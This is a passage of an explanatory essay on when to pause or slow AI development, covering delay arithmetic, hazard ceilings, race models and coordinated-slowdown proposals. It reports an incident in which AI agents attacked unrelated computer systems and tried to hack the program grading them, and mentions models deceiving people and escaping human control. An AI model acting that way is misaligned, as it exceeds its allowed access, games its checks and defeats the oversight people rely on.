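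Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely would wait about 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be 6% instead of 19%.

Existing people also want things that the model leaves out. They want their children to be happy, and many don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. Haggstrom points out that this doesn't answer people who care about generations not yet born.

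The gains would also be unequal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live, and 13 years for someone with 60. Even 13 years is probably too short, because young people have much less than a 1 in 60 chance of dying in most of those years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. This argument only holds if the benefits reach them. If only one person in ten received the treatments, the average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years, and launching at a 77% risk would still raise the average, even though the other nine would take that risk and gain nothing.

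The model's assumptions may be too optimistic about extending life with superintelligence and too pessimistic about extending it by other means. If medicine made great progress without superintelligence, the best pause would be longer. With a system that exists now, an 80% risk and slow later progress, the best pause is 6.3 years. If people already died as rarely as healthy 20-year-olds, it would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Death is also the worst possible result in the model. If a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, the acceptable risk would be lower.

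Haggstrom objects most strongly to the lack of consent. Asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Haggstrom thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority. Haggstrom also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom, replying to a similar complaint, wrote that what a launch would do for people is a separate question from who should decide. The two questions are separate in surgery too, but a surgeon who has shown that an operation is worthwhile still needs the patient's permission.

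Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of inviting a "motte-and-bailey", in which people use the paper to argue for speed and then, when challenged, describe the paper as a calculation based on one moral view. Bostrom accepts that people may misuse it like this, but insists that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, progress may be dangerously sudden when development resumes. A temporary pause could become permanent if the people in charge at each new deadline are young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

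### A ceiling on danger and a deadline

A regulator who allows a pause may therefore want to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both. The ceiling limits each month's hazard of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline limits how late any stage of development may arrive, because a rival might otherwise overtake the country that slows down.

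Gan separates two sources of danger. Danger per month comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up for as long as the model exists. Danger per step comes from advancing to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. If F is capability, the monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where h is the danger per month, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, dF/dt is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

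Slowing the development of superintelligence increases the total risk from dangers that accumulate each month, but doesn't change the total risk from dangers that come with each step of development. Suppose the chance of catastrophe during development is 75%, with half the hazard from each source. If developers take twice as long and learn nothing about safety, the chance rises to about 88%. Delay reduces the overall risk only if developers use it to learn enough about safety to outweigh the risk from the extra months.

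The numbers in Gan's main scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. In the scenario, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Requiring companies to show that their systems are safe would lower this chance to about 40%. The leading country can delay by up to about a year. Other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers put the risk much lower, at 5 to 25%, though over different periods.

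In the scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for three leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's monthly hazard would be 57 times as high, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17 months. Development may last up to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

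One workable policy is to learn first and then resume development. For 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the original 18-month path, with every stage a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so repeating the original capability research takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. The company can use the rest for more safety research.

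This policy fulfills both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no services for the first 30 months. If half of what researchers learn from early models doesn't apply to later ones, the policy works only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

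Most of the benefit comes from making AI safer, so it isn't quasi-option value. But information about how productive safety research is would also be valuable. If the regulator knew that the research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could spend only 7.5 months learning before resuming development. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years instead of 13%, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

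The ceiling alone is a weak protection, since a hazard of 0.049 every month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk under Gan's policy is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. The regulator also has to measure a hazard that nobody currently knows how to measure, and to check that work described as safety research isn't making models more capable.

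### When a later pause is worth more

To compare dates for a short pause, Gan assumes that development afterwards continues as it would have done. Each month of pause then reduces the total hazard by about

m × A − w.

The value of pausing for a month is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the danger per month of the model already in use. At the start of the scenario, with the usual share of computing power devoted to safety, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls over time because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead. After about 16 months, pausing does more harm than good.

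A later pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge gained from early models loses value. The next table shows the effect of a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
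|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points.

Bostrom recommends a late pause partly because he assumes safety research is most productive then. But his model also differs from Gan's in when the danger arises. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so hurrying through the earlier stages creates no danger of its own, whereas in Gan's, each AI system is dangerous while it is in use and each advance adds to the danger. The case for a late pause is therefore weaker if AI could escape human control before anyone decides to launch a superintelligence.

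A ceiling can also rule out the date that would reduce the total risk most. Under the assumptions in the last row, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the scenario's ceiling. If the ceiling is about three times as high, at 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and after month 15.8 the hazard has exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which leaves a total risk of 32%, compared with 27% for the best start without a ceiling.

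## Waiting while rivals advance

In the earlier factory example, the firm could wait a year for news about prices because nobody else could build. The option to wait is worth less if a rival might act first, so a firm may commit before it has learned what it needs to know, which economists call preemption.

### Moving early to avoid coming second

Suppose two firms can each build the factory for 1,600, but the market has room for only one. For a firm with no rival, building now is worth 600 and waiting for the news is worth 773. If both firms choose the same date, each has an even chance of getting the market. The table shows one firm's expected payoff.

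| The firm | If its rival waits | If its rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| builds now | 600 | 300 |
| waits | 386 | 0 |

Each firm does better by building now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and expect a payoff of 300 each, although they would expect 386 each if both waited.

If the factory instead costs 2,100, building now is worth 100, and waiting is worth 545 to a firm with no rivals. Two firms that both wait expect 273 each, so neither gains by building early. But a firm that expects its rival to build now should build too, because an even chance of 100 is better than getting nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With six or more firms, each one's share of the 545 is less than 100, so at least one will build early.

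*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) traces this kind of analysis partly to a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. In their model, the race to adopt a new technology pushes the leader to move so early that leading is worth no more than following. Steven Grenadier extended the idea to real options in 2002 and found that firms with many competitors invest almost as soon as net present value (NPV) is positive.

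### When going second is better

Waiting can still be valuable when a firm has a rival. Suppose the market has room for both factories at a cost of 1,600 each, but nobody can learn the long-run price of widgets until someone has sold them for a year. The first firm to build expects to gain 600, while a firm that watches before deciding expects to gain 773, so each would rather go second. A firm should hold back this year if it thinks its rival has more than a 24% chance of building, but if both hold back, neither learns the price.

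Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two firms in a research race may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough. Tan repeats Weeds's comparison of these firms to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint.

AI developers can learn from each other's mistakes when the damage is limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants every leading developer to act as if this had happened to them. But going second does not protect a developer from a catastrophe that harms everyone.

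### Release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers that each choose when to release an AI system. After t periods of development, the system's quality is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is perfect. The harm it does to society is the square of its shortfall from perfect quality. The first developer to release gets 70% of the market, and both discount profits at 10% a period.

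A developer with no rival would release after 2.40 periods, when quality is 91%. With one rival, the first release would come after 0.38 periods, when quality is 32%. Releasing after 2.64 periods would be best for society, so with these numbers almost all of the haste comes from competition and very little from developers ignoring the harm. With a third developer, the first release would come after about 0.17 periods.

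Qi concludes that both developers release at 0.38, but this doesn't fit the model. If one developer releases at 0.38, the other would earn 0.153 by releasing at the same time and 0.215 by waiting until 2.40, so only one should release early. The social loss from racing is then about half of what Qi reports.

Qi recommends a minimum quality standard, because neither developer has a reason to rush if neither can release before date 2.64. A tax equal to the harm would delay the first release only to date 0.78. Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period for regulatory review would make systems worse, because developers would stop work on them and submit them earlier to keep their place in the queue. But in the paper's profit formula, a fixed wait reduces the profits from leading and from following by the same proportion. The best time to submit therefore doesn't change, and the public would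 get the same system later.

The model assumes that more development always makes a system safer, though development can also make it more capable of doing harm. The main version has no uncertainty, so the system improves with time but the developer learns nothing by waiting. In an extension with uncertain harm, a developer can release the system to a few users first and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A larger first-mover advantage shortens this trial stage, so competition also reduces quasi-option value (QOV).

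The case for waiting depends heavily on whether a developer can reverse a release. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) distinguishes cheap, reversible patches from costly pivots, such as a new base model. In the model, a single firm observes its own technical performance, which drifts randomly, while buyers see only the noisy results the firm publishes. The firm does best to patch when performance falls to a lower threshold, pivot when it reaches an upper one, and otherwise do nothing. Buhai predicts that firms will publish less just before a major release, and that debt may distort the timing of pivots but should not affect the timing of easily reversed patches.

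Buhai's model has no rival developer, so it can't show how competition changes these triggers. The distinction between patches and pivots probably matters even more in a race, because a firm can withdraw a bad patch it rushed out but may be stuck with a rushed pivot.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan argues that developers might not slow down even if a mistake could kill everyone. Suppose safe advanced AI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deployment costs 10 and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side would lose 100. The first to deploy expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, and the other side expects −20. The expected loss from a catastrophe lowers both figures by 20, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Deploying first is better than coming second if V is above 12.5, but it is better than nobody deploying only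 if V is above 37.5.

If the catastrophe did 1,000 points of damage instead of 100, the second figure would rise to 262.5 but the first would stay at 12.5. Tan calls the gap between them the "suicide region". Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a developer believes that a rival's system has a 30% chance of causing the 100-point catastrophe, it should deploy first even if V is barely above zero.

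However, the catastrophe drops out of the comparison only if the rival is certain to deploy. If holding back creates a 10% chance that the rival will hold back too, the developer should deploy only if V is above 15 when the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, or above 37.5 when the loss would be 1,000.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new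 study finds* adds that limits on computing power could backfire when there are few firms, because firms with more resources can do more safety work.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simple race game. Their unsafe choices depended on what their opponents did and on fear of falling behind, as well as on their willingness to take risks. But an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when the danger is shared.

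### When rivals hold back together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and AI can advance faster. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

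Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that safety research can keep up with AI that develops at half speed, and that the discount rate is 15%. If the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research, the model gives these results for firms whose AI starts level with it.

| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes |
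|---|---|
| Below 5% | Permanent racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

At a risk of 7%, pacing is worth 10 years of today's profits to each firm and racing is worth 8.3. Both firms prefer pacing, but each should race if it expects the other to race regardless, as with the factory that costs 2,100. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it could keep up with AI advancing at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research, the firms may race even when the risk is high, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

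Secrecy also makes pacing harder. A firm that races in secret for a year while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead of half a year's development, which the rival can never make up. In this example, pacing can last at a risk of 7% if firms discover each other's progress within about 4.7 years, but at 5.5% they have to discover it within about a year.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a race where a firm that stops can't start again and the danger comes only from developing AI further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable point, beyond which a firm would want to stop if its rival had. Either firm can then stop and rely on the other to follow. If detection is slow, the firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection removes that outcome but tempts each firm to let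 the other stop first. When firms trust each other only moderately, an early stop can therefore become harder before it becomes easier as monitoring improves.

Some developers describe their own position this way. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

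### Spending a lead

A developer that is well ahead can pause without anyone's agreement. In the original factory example, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 22%. Suppose a pause offers an AI developer the same proportional gain, and its rivals are equally likely to catch up at any time between 6 and 18 months from now. The developer would have a 17% chance of losing its lead during an eight-month pause, so that pause would be worthwhile. A nine-month pause would raise the chance to 25%, which is above the threshold.

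Estimates of the real lead are rough. Under the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan used in the scenario described earlier, the leading country could delay by up to about a year. Chan testified to a US House committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. Gan's policy of learning for 12 months before resuming development would use up a one-year lead.

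A single company also cannot use its country's lead as time to wait. Qi notes that four American developers released leading models within two weeks in November 2025. If one of them had paused for a year, the others would have overtaken it long before any Chinese company did.

This was roughly Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. According to Qi, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. One company's decision is weak evidence for the release-timing model because the model's assumptions are so specific, though Qi treats it as confirmation. Two months later, Anthropic unilaterally held back Claude Mythos Preview, so competition had not ruled out every delay.

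### Agreements and limits set in advance

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that society may need "the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The employees are asking for the option to slow down later.

In September 2026, Amodei went further and called for slower progress now, in three steps:

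1. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like that of employees, and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

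The first step deals directly with the secrecy problem, since evaluators can reveal a company's progress before it releases anything.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a more ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and safely (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox explain that the extra decade is for making AI safe, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. The plan also has less cooperative alternatives, including one listed by Timewell in which the United States uses part of its lead over China to work on safety.

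Agreements can also make losing less damaging. In Tan's model, if the loser were sure of 40% of the prize, a developer would have no reason to deploy first unless V were above 62.5. With a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, deploying also becomes better than a world in which nobody deploys when V passes 62.5, so the suicide region disappears.

OpenAI proposes agreeing on limits before anyone reaches them. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. With a limit set in advance, every developer knows what would count as breaking the agreement. Developers would also find it harder to keep redefining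 success, something Adner and Levinthal saw as a weakness of firms that hold real options.

Such limits need a measure of capability that rivals can compare. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. The two companies therefore agree that they need a shared measure but disagree about which one to use.

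So far, governments have mostly agreed on principles. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

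### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Many people doubt that countries would keep such an agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". If inspectors can't see what companies do inside their data centres, an agreement slows those who keep it and gives the lead to those who cheat. A careful developer could then lose its influence over how others deploy the technology. This objection is weaker if inspectors can detect cheating quickly, but nobody has yet shown that this works between rival countries.

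A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh report this criticism from Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, and the race models give it some support. Qi finds that a market with fewer firms can be safer, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so a policy that keeps newcomers out might both reduce risk and raise the leaders' profits. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. The proposal could still be right, but the benefit to leading companies is a reason for people outside them to set the limits. A safety standard that newcomers can meet would do less to protect the leaders than a cap on the number of developers.

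Even a perfectly enforced pause has no QOV if nobody learns from it. Amodei thinks the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have had this problem. The models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour researchers now worry about, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly.

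Sceptics can reply that today's models may be just as poor a guide to superintelligence. An agreement could let researchers keep building stronger models to study them, but then inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from an attempt to get ahead.
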